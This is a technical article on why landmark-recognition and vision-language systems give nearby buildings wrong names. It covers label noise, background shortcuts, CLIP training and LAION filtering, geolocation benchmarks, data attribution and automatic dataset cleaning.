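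Retraining the last layer can't restore information that the network has already discarded. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that important attributes sometimes disappear before the last layer, and report significant gains when they use features from all the layers. Reliance on texture seems harder to fix than reliance on backgrounds. In pictures where shape and texture conflicted, Kirichenko and colleagues' standard network followed the shape 21.4% of the time. Retraining the last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while a whole network trained on those pictures reached 81.4%.

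These methods need group labels, which record the surroundings as well as the name. Group-robust training needs them for every training photo, and retraining the last layer needs them for a smaller set. Several newer methods try to identify the rare photos automatically by their high loss, but mislabelled photos often have a high loss too. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by switching Waterbirds labels at random. Each figure is worst-group accuracy.

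| Method | Photos that need group labels | No labels switched | 30% switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group-robust training | Training and validation | 90.6% | 52.2% |
| Favouring photos with a high loss, then retraining the last layer | Validation only | 88.3% | 52.9% |
| Correcting labels from similar photos, then retraining the last layer | Validation only | 91.0% | 68.9% |
| Favouring photos similar to trusted ones | Validation only | 90.9% | 85.3% |

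The last method is their own. It starts with a small trusted set of correctly labelled photos, mostly or entirely from the rare groups, and compares each training photo's embedding with those of the trusted photos that share its label. A photo of the chapel labelled "cathedral" should look unlike the trusted photos of the cathedral, so it gets little weight.

Jo and colleagues then put wrong labels only in the rare groups, which is closest to the case of tourists on the square. As the share of wrong labels in those groups rose from 10% to 60%, the score of the method that corrects labels fell from 88.1% to 7.5%, presumably because most of the similar photos it used were also mislabelled. Jo and colleagues' own method still scored 78.3% when 60% of the labels in those groups were wrong. This is a strong result, but it depends on having trusted examples of each rare group, and they say that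 groups with no such examples remain an open problem.

That is a serious limitation for landmarks, because someone would have to find a correctly labelled photo of the chapel from the square, and do the same for many thousands of other buildings with only a few photos each. But the groups may not have to be exact. In the hair-colour test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the relevant group label, gender, with whether a person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% for the exact groups and 37.8% for standard training. For landmarks, camera coordinates might be a similarly rough substitute, separating photos taken on the square from those taken on the riverbank.

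Reliance on background is still a concern in current systems. Place recognition software estimates where a photo was taken. *Region Matters* (2026) criticizes recent methods for matching entire images without filtering out irrelevant background. The square helps the software locate the photo, even when it is a poor guide to which building is in the frame. A system could therefore get the location right and still label the chapel as the cathedral.

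Vision-language models may have the same weakness. According to *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), they may still rely on the background when the evidence for an object is missing, unclear or contradictory. They are harder to test because they have no fixed list of names and learn from far more varied data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) provides tests for associations that are relevant but not generally reliable, unlike the contrived ones in Waterbirds. A landmark's association with its surroundings is of this kind, since the square really is next to the cathedral.

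## Web captions and models that answer in words

Vision-language models learn names from whole captions instead of single tags. Many of these captions are alt text, the short description a web page's author can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. A caption has room for a landmark's full name, but its author can confuse two neighbouring buildings as easily as someone adding a tag.

### Learning from pictures and captions

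CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-documented model of this kind. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the web. They searched for texts containing one of 500,000 queries, including common words from English Wikipedia and the titles of its more popular articles, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The cap limits how far a famous cathedral can dominate the collection, but a chapel without a popular article may have no query of its own.

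Models learned slowly when trained to predict the exact words of a caption, because people write such varied things about a picture. Radford and colleagues switched to the easier task of matching each caption in a batch to its picture, which made learning about four times as efficient.

The method is called contrastive training. One network computes an embedding for each picture and another computes one for each caption. The similarity s(i, k) between picture i and caption k is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it is 1 when they point the same way. For a batch of N pairs, the loss on the picture side is

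L = −(1/N) × Σᵢ log [exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ)]

where τ, the temperature, controls how sharply the model separates similar scores. A matching formula compares each caption with all the pictures, and the total loss is the average of the two. This is the cross-entropy loss again, with the captions in the batch in place of a fixed list of names.

Suppose a batch has three pairs: a photo of the cathedral with the caption "The cathedral at dusk", a photo of the chapel with the wrong caption "Our visit to the cathedral", and another photo of the chapel with the caption "The chapel by the river". The model already recognises both buildings, and gives a similarity of 0.30 when a photo and a caption are about the same building and 0.16 when they aren't. τ is 0.07, its initial value in CLIP's training. The table shows, on a common scale, how strongly the next training step pulls each photo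 and caption together or pushes them apart.

| Photo | "The cathedral at dusk" | "Our visit to the cathedral" | "The chapel by the river" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | Pull 0.74 | Push 1.26 | Push 0.13 |
| Chapel, with the wrong caption | Push 0.21 | Pull 1.79 | Push 1.26 |
| Chapel, with the right caption | Push 0.21 | Push 0.21 | Pull 0.74 |

The strongest pull in training moves a photo of the chapel towards a caption that names the cathedral. Training also strongly pushes that photo away from the only caption that names the chapel. It pushes the photo of the cathedral away from a caption that names the cathedral, because that caption came with a different picture.

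CLIP's real batches held 32,768 pairs, so common names turned up in them far more often than rare ones. In the earlier example, people used "cathedral" 9,000 times and "chapel" 25 times. If those were captions among the 400 million pairs, an average batch would contain 0.74 captions that name the cathedral and 0.002 that name the chapel. Training would often push photos of the chapel away from other people's cathedral captions, and hardly ever from chapel captions. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when

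exp(s/τ) is proportional to P(caption | picture) / P(caption)

This favours distinctive names over common ones, as did the method that named a photo cluster after the tag with the largest share of its uses in that cluster. For a photo of the chapel, the right-hand side is 160 times larger for "chapel" than for "cathedral", even though 45 of the chapel's 65 captions are wrong.

In theory, contrastive training therefore has an advantage over an ordinary classifier, which would favour "cathedral". It is unclear how much of this advantage remains in practice, because 25 captions are very few to learn a building from. Models that write their answers also learn mostly by predicting the next word of a text. This training uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss again, which favours whichever name most captions give.

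### Filtering pairs by similarity

OpenAI did not release its 400 million pairs. Most open replications of CLIP instead use web collections, most often from the LAION family, according to the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026).

*LAION-400M* (2021) describes a dataset of images and their alt text, gathered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Its makers dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 KB of image data. They then used CLIP to measure the similarity between each remaining image and its text, and removed pairs that scored below 0.3, a threshold they chose by looking at examples. For the larger collection in *LAION-5B* (2022), the thresholds were 0.28 for English text and 0.26 for other languages. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that this collection had 50 billion pairs before the CLIP filtering.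 About 5.85 billion remained afterward.

*DataComp* (2023) provides a benchmark for comparing filters on the same pool of image-caption pairs from the web. With a pool of 1.28 billion pairs, training on the 30% with the highest CLIP similarity raised the average score on 38 tests to 52.7 out of 100, from 43.7 without filtering. Training on only the top 10% gave 48.3, so a stricter filter is not always better. With a pool ten times larger, training on the top 30% gave 63.8, compared with 62.1 without filtering.

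These gains are real, but removing mismatched captions is a different job from removing a plausible wrong name. Suppose CLIP gives these similarities to four possible captions for a photo of the chapel, which is called St Wilfrid's:

| Caption | Similarity | Kept at a threshold of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| "IMG_4032" | 0.12 | No |
| "Cheap flights from £29" | 0.10 | No |
| "The old Gothic cathedral" | 0.30 | Yes |
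| "St Wilfrid's" | 0.24 | No |

The filter removes junk captions, but it compares each caption's score with a threshold and doesn't check the building's true name. A caption that describes the stonework well can therefore pass while naming the wrong building, and a correct but obscure name may fail because the model has learned little about it.

There appears to be no published count of how many wrong landmark names get through such filters, but many probably do. Most of the models that De Leon and colleagues tested on Philippine heritage sites often confused sites of the same type, and a model that can't tell two churches apart is unlikely to give the wrong one's name a low score.

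Existing measurements of mismatched captions would also miss this error. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) used software to list the things visible in each image and compared them with the words in its caption. It found no overlap in 36.5% of pairs in a collection of 15 million Flickr photos, but in only 5.3% of pairs in LAION-400M. One shared item was enough for a pair to count as matched, so a photo of the chapel captioned "The cathedral under a blue sky" could pass because of the sky.

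Filtering can also carry one model's mistakes into the next. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the 2 billion pairs in LAION-2B were filtered with OpenAI's CLIP, which closely ties models trained on that collection to CLIP. If CLIP had learned to label the chapel a cathedral, it would score the wrong captions higher than the right ones, and filtering by those scores would leave even fewer correct names in the next model's training data. CLIP also learned to read words in pictures, so a signpost to the cathedral in a photo of the chapel might raise the wrong caption's score.

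### Rewriting the captions

Another approach is synthetic recaptioning, in which a model generates a new caption from each picture to replace or supplement the alt text. *VeCLIP* (2023) uses captions enriched with visual detail to train CLIP. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recaptions a subset of a cleaned LAION collection for models that generate images.

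Recaptioning a photo of the chapel as "a small stone church beside a river" would remove the cathedral's name, but it would also remove the name St Wilfrid's from a caption that had it right. Udandarao and colleagues note that the makers of CC-3M, an older collection of 3 million captions, cleaned the captions to contain only common nouns. A model trained on those captions alone could learn what a cathedral looks like, but not the name of any particular one.

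A captioning model can supply the right name only if it recognizes the landmark. In an example from *VeriTrip* (2026), a benchmark for travel planning, a model was given a photo of Wudaoying Hutong, a well-known alley in Beijing. It recognized the type of street but not the specific alley, and recommended visiting "hutongs".

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) reports that the model Pixtral-12B failed to identify the subject of about 24% of images, which ranged from banknotes to landscapes and architecture. In a check of 100 failures, the most common were answers in different words and answers that were too broad, such as Jackson County for the community of City Point, Wisconsin. Others confused similar things, such as two ocean liners. A recaptioning model with the same faults would sometimes omit a landmark's name, give the surrounding town instead, or name a lookalike.

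Wrong names in captions written by a model could do more harm than those in the original captions. Tourists make different mistakes about a chapel, and some get its name right, whereas a single captioning model is likely to repeat the same mistake across many photos of the building. This is systematic label noise. Training on both the old and new captions would preserve the correct names that people wrote, but also the wrong ones.

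### Rare names and famous buildings

Models know most about whatever appears most often in their training data. Udandarao and colleagues measured this for 4,029 concepts, mostly ordinary ones such as types of animals, objects and scenes. They counted how many training pairs had the concept in both the image and the caption, then tested 34 models on it. Across model designs and five collections, they found roughly

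accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of matching pairs)

where a and b depend on the model and the test. Going from 100 pairs to 1,000 therefore helps about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. If each tenfold increase added 8 points, a cathedral with 9,000 correct captions would have a lead of about 20 points over a chapel with 25.

Models might do worse on rare concepts only because the training data have fewer pictures like those in the test. To check, Udandarao and colleagues used a model trained on a collection of 200 million image-caption pairs, with the 50 million most similar to the test pictures removed. Accuracy fell, but the model still did worse on rarer concepts, as did models trained entirely on artificial images and captions.

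More than two thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data, and mostly the same ones were rare in every collection. Switching to another web collection is therefore unlikely to help a model recognise a chapel that few people photograph. On a test of 290 rare concepts, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet, though the gap appeared narrower for larger models. None of these results directly measure accuracy on landmark names, and a count based on broad concepts doesn't separate one cathedral from another.

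The clearest evidence about famous buildings comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which tested how well models estimate when buildings were built. Its dataset contains photos of 55,546 buildings in 157 countries and uses a year of Wikipedia page views as a measure of fame. The table gives the share of estimates for buildings in a test set that were within five years of the correct date.

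| Model | Buildings with under 100 views | Buildings with over 100,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.2% | 58.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.5% | 32.7% |
| CLIP, with no further training | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B, an image network | 16.6% | 12.7% |

The chatbots did much better on famous buildings, while the models that don't write answers did worse. Szu-Tu and colleagues suggest that renovations and mixed styles make famous buildings harder to date by appearance, and that the chatbots probably recall facts about buildings they have memorized. This explanation is convincing, but the models are now old, and the percentages imply that the most famous group contained only about 113 buildings. The test also didn't measure whether the models could name the buildings, and a model could recognize a chapel without knowing its date.

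In one part of *LiveGeo*, a more recent benchmark (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), models must identify an exact place from clues, and the best of nine models succeeded 37.1% of the time. In one failure, which the researchers call "Landmark Bias", Claude Opus 5 chose St Pancras station in London over the correct hotel because the station was the most prominent candidate. The same kind of error would give a chapel the name of a cathedral, but one example doesn't show how common it is.

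Officially important buildings aren't reliably easier for models to name. De Leon and colleagues found that when the answer options were all of the same type, models averaged 61.9% on sites with a high heritage designation and 74.1% on the rest. Part of the difference arose because many of the designated sites were churches, which were hard to tell apart despite their official importance. After adjusting for the mix of building types, the gap was still 5.7 points. This doesn't contradict the findings on web frequency, because a government's list of important churches is a poor measure of how often people photograph and write about them.

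### Coordinates are not names

Recent claims that AI can identify where a photo was taken are mostly about coordinates. In September 2026, Anthropic said its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. Postma and Ramalho tested this for Bellingcat in *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?* (2026), asking each model for a single pair of coordinates for each of 52 photos that nobody had published online.

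The best models, Anthropic's Opus and Fable and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, did markedly better than those in Bellingcat's 2025 tests. They placed more than half of the 52 photos within 25 km, and several models placed at least ten within 1 km. No model came close to finding the exact spot reliably.

Locating a photo to within 1 km is impressive for a country road, but it isn't precise enough to identify a building. Canberra's old and new parliament buildings are less than 1 km apart, so a model could confuse them and still count as correct at that distance. It could also name the right building but give poor coordinates.

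A common way of scoring these tests almost ignores such errors. Postma and Ramalho used a score modelled on GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess where a street photo comes from. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, give the formula as

score = 5000 × exp(−10d/D)

where d is the error in kilometres and D is about 14,917 km for a world map. An answer 100 metres off scores 4,999.7, and one 25 km off still scores 4,917. Postma and Ramalho therefore added a logarithmic score, in which cutting an error from 5 km to 500 metres counts as much as cutting it from 500 km to 50 km. That is fairer to precise answers, but it still measures distance and not whether the name is right.

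Mao and colleagues scored coordinates and place names separately, and the models ranked differently on each. On locations the researchers chose themselves, Qwen3.7-Plus averaged 3,996 points for coordinates, ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 3,164. But Fable named 62.5% of places correctly, which tied for the best result, while Qwen named 42.5%. Missing answers may explain some of the difference, since they account for most of the 38.6% of all coordinate attempts on those locations that scored zero. The test covered the names of streets, cities, states and countries, and the researchers excluded locations whose first view showed a famous landmark, so the results are weak evidence of how well the models name buildings.

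With landmarks, a wrong name can also lead to a wrong location. De Leon and colleagues asked models which of four parts of the Philippines a site was in, giving either its name or its photo. Every model did worse with the photo, by 7.6 to 24 points. They found that the best model's errors came mostly from mistaking the site for another and giving that other site's location.

Even an easy photo can produce a large error. In *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 removed the coordinates from ten of their colleagues' photos and asked several tools to locate them. ChatGPT had a median error of 0.39 km. The photo the fact-checkers had rated easiest showed a street beside the Hall of Justice in Los Angeles, with a bus stop sign and a landmark building in view, but Gemini placed it in Japan. They ran the test only once, so it is better evidence that such errors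 happen than of which tool is best.

### Repeating a false location from the web

A model that can search the web may find a false location that someone else attached to the same picture. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 warn that once a model has picked a wrong candidate, further searches can easily keep adding support for it. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) covers cases where the false claim is already online. The British fact-checking charity searched Lens with stills from misleading videos it had investigated, then read the AI overviews, the summaries that Google sometimes places above the search results.

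For at least ten clips, the overviews repeated false claims or failed to identify the footage as fake. One overview placed a crowd on what appears to be a beach in Goa, India, on "Dover Beach, a pebble beach on the coast of England", because social media posts had claimed that the video showed asylum seekers arriving in Dover. Another repeated a false claim that a mosque fire in Indonesia had happened in Barcelona. Like Gemini's description of a window in Hart House, the Dover overview added a detail that belonged to the wrong place.

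Google told Full Fact that the problem was in the visual search results, not the overviews. It said Lens had found web pages and posts that correctly matched the image but contained false information, and the overview drew on them. This explanation is plausible for Dover and Barcelona, and it describes the same failure as matching a photo correctly but giving it the name of a neighbouring landmark.

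The explanation fits other cases less well. Full Fact searched for two frames, moments apart, from a video game clip that people had shared as real combat. The overview for one frame described a gun system that intercepts incoming projectiles, and the overview for the other described a SpaceX rocket launch. The overviews also changed when Full Fact repeated a search, so a single wrong answer may come partly from a false web page and partly from the model.

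Full Fact chose clips with false claims attached, so its results don't show how often overviews get ordinary photos wrong. Bellingcat's test used 52 photos that had never been online, so no model could find a copy with a false caption and repeat it. A model could do well on that test and still give the wrong name for a widely shared picture of a landmark.

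## Finding the cause of a particular wrong name

Suppose a user photographs the chapel from the square and the system returns "cathedral". This could have at least six causes. Most of the stored or training photos of the chapel may carry the cathedral's name. The system may have recognized the square instead of the building. The two buildings may look alike. The chapel may be missing from the index or from the classifier's list. The system may have used the photo's coordinates to favour the best-known landmark nearby (a location prior). A language model may have made up a plausible name.

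Anyone with an image editor can test some of these causes by changing one thing in the photo and searching again. The table shows the result to expect if the wrong name has only one cause.

| Cause | Photo cropped to the chapel | Chapel covered up | Chapel on a new background | Coordinates deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | "Cathedral" | Another name or none | "Cathedral" | "Cathedral" |
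| Shared background | "Chapel" | "Cathedral" | "Chapel" | "Cathedral" |
| Real resemblance | "Cathedral" | Another name or none | "Cathedral" | "Cathedral" |
| Chapel missing from the index | Any name but "chapel" | Depends on the background | Any name but "chapel" | Any name but "chapel" |
| Location prior | "Cathedral" | "Cathedral" | "Cathedral" | "Chapel" |
| Invention by a language model | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

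Wrong labels and real resemblance would lead to the same answers in every case, so editing cannot show which is the cause. A missing chapel is also hard to distinguish from these two causes if the system keeps answering "cathedral".

### Tests open to an outsider

The edits can give misleading results. Some software deletes a photo's coordinates when it saves a cropped copy, so an error caused by a location prior can look like one caused by a shared background. Deleting the coordinates doesn't remove any visible clues to the place. If the system still answers "cathedral" with the chapel covered, the square is enough to produce the name, but it may not be what produced the name for the original photo.

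A tester can also repeat a Lens search with the location permission turned off. At Yale, Russell could have sent Gemini a copy of his photo without coordinates.

Tests on chatbots require repeated trials because the answers vary. Suppose a chatbot answers "cathedral" in eight of ten tries with the original photo and three of ten with the cropped one. If cropping made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

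The matching photos, if the service shows them, are more informative than the edits. If they show the chapel but are labelled as the cathedral on their web pages, the matching worked and the labels are wrong. If they show the cathedral, the matching failed. Searching for the chapel by name can then help check whether photos of it are missing from the index, although a text search may not use the same index.

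### The horse classifier that relied on a watermark

Editing a photo only helps if the tester knows what to remove. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known case in which the clue came from a heatmap, which colours each part of a photo by how much it contributed to the answer.

The researchers used PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photos, to compare a neural network pretrained on ImageNet with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of a picture statistically. The two scored almost the same for recognizing horses (81.60 and 80.45 out of 100), although the network did much better across all 20 classes (72.12 against 59.99).

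To make the heatmaps, software worked backwards through each system and divided its score among the pixels, so that

f(x) = Σ R(p), summed over all pixels p

where f(x) is the score for "horse" on photo x and R(p) is the part assigned to pixel p. The network's score came mainly from the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's score came mainly from the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the collection and found similar watermarks on about 20% of the horse photos. Nobody had noticed them for almost a decade.

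They then removed the watermark from a horse photo. The Fisher vector classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the watermark to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Together, the two edits are strong evidence that the classifier relied on the watermark.

Correcting labels would not have helped, because the watermarked photos did show horses. Researchers call this kind of shortcut a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was relying on the facial expressions of the people asking the questions.

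The neural network also relied on a shortcut. Lapuschkin and colleagues had padded photos to make them square, and the network used the plain blue padding around many aeroplane photos as evidence of an aeroplane. They missed this when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only when software grouped similar heatmaps together.

Heatmaps are much less useful for finding wrong labels. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) compared networks trained on the same photo with the correct label and with a wrong one, and the heatmaps for that photo looked similar. In a separate test, heatmaps did reveal a misleading background.

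A heatmap also can't highlight something that isn't in the photo. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, added a red square to training photos of sheep but not to those of cows. The network then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. A standard heatmap of one such photo highlighted the sheep, which gave no hint of the problem. Similarly, if nearly all the training photos of the chapel include the river, a heatmap of a photo without the river won't reveal that the system was relying on it.

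### Tracing the answer to training photos

Someone with access to the system's data can look up the labelled photos whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's photo. If the system takes names directly from an index, the wrong name came from these photos' labels. They can correct the labels and search again without retraining anything. If the name changes to "chapel", the stored labels caused the error.

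A classifier does not look up photos when it answers, so the nearest ones are only suspects. Data attribution tries to estimate how much each training photo contributed to a particular answer. Its classic tool is the influence function, which approximates what would happen if one photo counted slightly more in training:

effect of photo i ≈ −∇f × H⁻¹ × ∇L(i)

Here f is the network's score for "cathedral" on the user's photo, and L(i) is the loss on training photo i. The symbol ∇ stands for how each of these changes with the network's weights, and H describes how the total training loss curves around the final weights. A positive result means giving photo i more weight in training would raise the score for "cathedral".

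H has a row and a column for every weight. For a network with 11 million weights, which is small by current standards, H has about 121 trillion entries, so software has to approximate it. The formula also assumes a simpler training problem than real neural networks have.

TRAK (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) finds the training photos that a network's answer depended on. It replaces the network with a simpler model that behaves similarly near the final weights, compresses the calculations with random projections, and averages the results over several trained networks. In one test, TRAK with 100 networks found these photos about as well as an older method that needed 50,000 networks.

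Park and colleagues also showed that the most similar training photos are not always the most influential. They trained CLIP models on captioned photos, then retrained them without 400 examples selected for a particular photo and caption. Removing the examples selected by TRAK lowered the similarity between the photo and its caption by 0.36, while removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11. The training photos that look most like the user's chapel photo may therefore not be the ones that caused a network to label it as the cathedral.

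Attribution can also flag photos that may be mislabelled. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled photos often have a strong influence on their own loss, because the network has to learn them individually. Training on similar photos usually helps the network fit correctly labelled ones. In the chapel example, most of the photos are mislabelled and help the network fit one another, so the method might flag the correctly labelled photos instead.

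Tests where one class was mislabelled as another gave mixed results. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026) relabelled 20% of handwritten 9s as 4s, then scored each training example by its influence on the network's mistakes. One threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.40% of the correct ones. They then did the same with chest X-rays, changing 20% of the positive labels for one condition to negative. For one misclassified X-ray, only three of the ten most harmful training examples had a changed label. Both tests were easier than the chapel case because most labels for the affected class were still correct.

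### How reliable attribution is

Researchers usually check an attribution method by training networks on many random subsets of the data and comparing the networks' outputs with the method's predictions. A rank correlation of 1 means the method put the results in the right order, and 0 means its order had no relation to the right one.

Attribution can be very accurate on small networks. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) calculated influence exactly by working backwards through the entire training run. When they removed random 1% portions of CIFAR-10, their predictions correlated at 0.96 with the real results, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. But according to Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, the exact method needs a separate pass through training for each answer to be explained. They developed versions that need less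 computation and tested them on a small image network and a language model with 92 million weights.

Approximate methods can be accurate or inaccurate depending on how the network was trained. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that many of them assume a different training algorithm from the one developers normally use. Even with this corrected, the correlation with real retraining ranged from 0.09 to 0.84. For one small image network, it was 0.79 when training changed the weights in small steps and 0.09 when the steps were 100 times larger.

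There is little evidence on large image models. *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) covers image generators, including Stable Diffusion. It reports that removing the images its method selected, retraining the model and regenerating a picture changed the result considerably. It also cautions that earlier studies suggest influence-based methods may work less well on very large models. Nobody seems to have published a similar test on a large landmark recognizer, so any photos identified as influential for such a model are best treated as possible causes to check.

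### Correcting the labels and retraining

An attribution score estimates the effect of a whole training example, including the building, the background and the label, so even a perfect score would not prove that the label caused the wrong name. A photo of the chapel taken from the square and labelled "cathedral" may be influential because the label is wrong, or because few other photos were taken from there. Removing the photo takes away both the wrong label and the rare view, so it does not show which one mattered.

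To isolate the effect of the labels, an investigator has to correct them and retrain the system on the same photos with the same settings. If the system then gives the right name, the wrong labels caused the error. None of the other tests changes only the labels. For an index search, the equivalent test is to correct the stored names, although this doesn't undo any damage that wrong labels did to the embeddings during training.

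One retrained network is not enough, because networks trained on the same data can give different answers. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured this on CIFAR-10. For a typical test picture, the variance from random differences between training runs was 3.43 times the variance from changing the training data. They show that this noise lowers the measured correlation to

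measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + 3.43/R)

where R is the number of networks trained on each subset. A perfect attribution method would appear to score only 0.48 with one network per subset, 0.77 with five and 0.92 with twenty. Correcting most of a building's labels may have a larger effect than leaving out random photos, but an investigator would still need several networks with the original labels and several with the corrected ones.

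Retraining is feasible for a small classifier, but extremely expensive for a model the size of Gemini. A company could retrain a smaller model instead, but the result might not apply to the product that gave the wrong name.

### Testing one photo of the chapel

Suppose the developer of a landmark classifier investigates the user's photo, and the tests give these results:

| Test | Result | What it suggests | What another result would suggest |
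|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the same photo ten times | "Cathedral" every time | The answer is not a random guess | Changing names would suggest invention, if a language model writes the answer |
| Delete the coordinates | "Cathedral" | The error does not need a location prior | "Chapel" would point to the location prior |
| Crop to the chapel | "Cathedral" | The error does not need the square | "Chapel" would point to the background |
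| Cover the chapel | No name | The answer depends on the building | "Cathedral" would mean the square is enough to produce the name |
| Inspect the ten nearest training photos | All show the chapel, and seven have the label "cathedral" | Wrong labels are the main suspect | Photos of the cathedral would suggest resemblance, or a missing chapel if the collection has no photos of it |
| Train ten networks with the original labels and ten with corrected ones | Nine of the first ten answer "cathedral", and one of the second ten | Wrong labels caused most of the errors | Similar numbers in both groups would mean the labels were not the main cause |

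If correcting the labels had no effect, a gap as large as nine against one would turn up about 0.1% of the time.

Real results may be harder to interpret because two causes can work together. In the earlier example, visitors gave the cathedral's name to seven of the ten chapel photos that included the square. A network might learn the wrong name only for that view. Either cropping out the square or correcting the seven labels could then produce the right answer, so success in one test would not rule out the other cause.

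## What automatic cleaning can and cannot remove

An investigator can correct the labels on photos of one chapel by hand, but Weyand and colleagues' collection has 4.13 million training photos. Software cleans collections of that size by checking whether photos with the same label match one another. This is much easier than checking whether the label is right, and the two checks catch different errors.

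### The three-match rule

The filter came from smlyaka, the competition team of Ozaki and Yokoo, and Weyand and colleagues released the cleaned photos alongside the raw ones. Yokoo, Simo-Serra and colleagues (2020), in *Two-stage Discriminative Re-ranking for Large-scale Landmark Retrieval*, describe three steps:

1. A network trained on Google's older landmark collection computes an embedding for every photo. The software then finds each photo's 1,000 nearest neighbours in the whole training set.
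2. From these neighbours, it takes up to 100 with the same label as the photo and applies geometric verification. Two photos match if about 30 or more points are consistent.
3. It keeps the photo if at least three others match it.

Automatic cleaning cut the collection from 4,132,914 photos with 203,094 labels to 1,580,470 photos with 81,313 labels, keeping 38% of the photos and 40% of the labels. The team's first version kept 1.92 million photos and 104,912 labels. The published settings of the two versions look almost identical, so presumably some other setting changed.

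The rule works well on isolated, unrelated photos because a portrait of the architect or a picture of a basketball game rarely has three matching photos under the same label.

### Wrong labels that confirm each other

The filter keeps photos of the wrong building if there are enough of them. In the chapel example, the label "cathedral" covers 1,000 photos of the cathedral and 45 of the chapel. Each of those 45 can match up to 44 others with the same wrong label, so the filter keeps them. It also keeps the 20 photos labelled "chapel", so photos of the chapel with the wrong name still outnumber those with the right one by 45 to 20.

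Cleaning can make the labels worse. In the earlier example of ten chapel photos taken from the square, seven were mislabelled as the cathedral. If views from the square don't match views from the river, each of those seven can match six others with the same label, so the filter keeps them. Each of the three correctly labelled photos can match only two, so the filter removes them, and the network gets no correctly labelled photo of the chapel from the square.

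This follows from the rule, but neither paper discusses it or reports how often it happens. The first step searches across all labels and will often find the same building under two names, but the second step ignores any neighbour with a different label. Comparing those neighbours would reveal the conflict, although choosing the label by a simple count would still give "cathedral".

Matching points are also imperfect evidence that two photos show the same building, and even 30 of them don't rule out a similar building nearby. When Yokoo and colleagues used geometric verification to reorder search results, their retrieval score fell from 30.2 to 23.8. After looking at the results, they suspected that parts of different landmarks often aligned well enough to match. But verification helped when Weyand and colleagues added it to another system, raising its score for naming landmarks from 32.4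 to 56.4.

Ko, Shin and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark on Tricks for Large-scale Image Retrieval*, used a different rule. They clustered the photos under each label by appearance and kept only the largest cluster. Under "cathedral", that cluster would show the cathedral, so the rule would probably remove the 45 photos of the chapel. This would work even though most photos of the chapel have the wrong name, because the chapel appears in only a small minority of the photos labelled "cathedral".

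The largest-cluster rule fails when most photos under a label show something else. Only 18% of the Flickr photos tagged "Empire State Building" in the 2006 count showed the building. If the largest cluster were photos of the view from its observation deck, the rule would keep those and delete the photos of the building.

### What the filter throws away

To pass the three-match rule, a landmark needs at least four photos that are similar enough to match. The filter removed 121,781 landmarks, mostly ones with few photos. A classifier trained on the cleaned collection cannot return the names of the removed landmarks.

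Most of the deleted photos had landmark labels that remain in the cleaned collection. *2nd Place Solution to Google Landmark Retrieval 2021* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the raw collection had 3,223,078 photos under the 81,313 remaining labels. About 1.64 million of the 2.55 million deleted photos therefore came from these labels, which lost half their photos on average. The other 910,000 came from labels that were removed entirely, at about seven photos each.

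Some of those 1.64 million photos were junk, but others showed interiors or unusual views. Photos of a museum's façade don't match photos of the paintings inside. The filter may keep a famous painting because enough people photographed it, but it removes a side chapel that only two people photographed. It therefore favours the most common views, which may strengthen a model's shortcut of relying on the surroundings.

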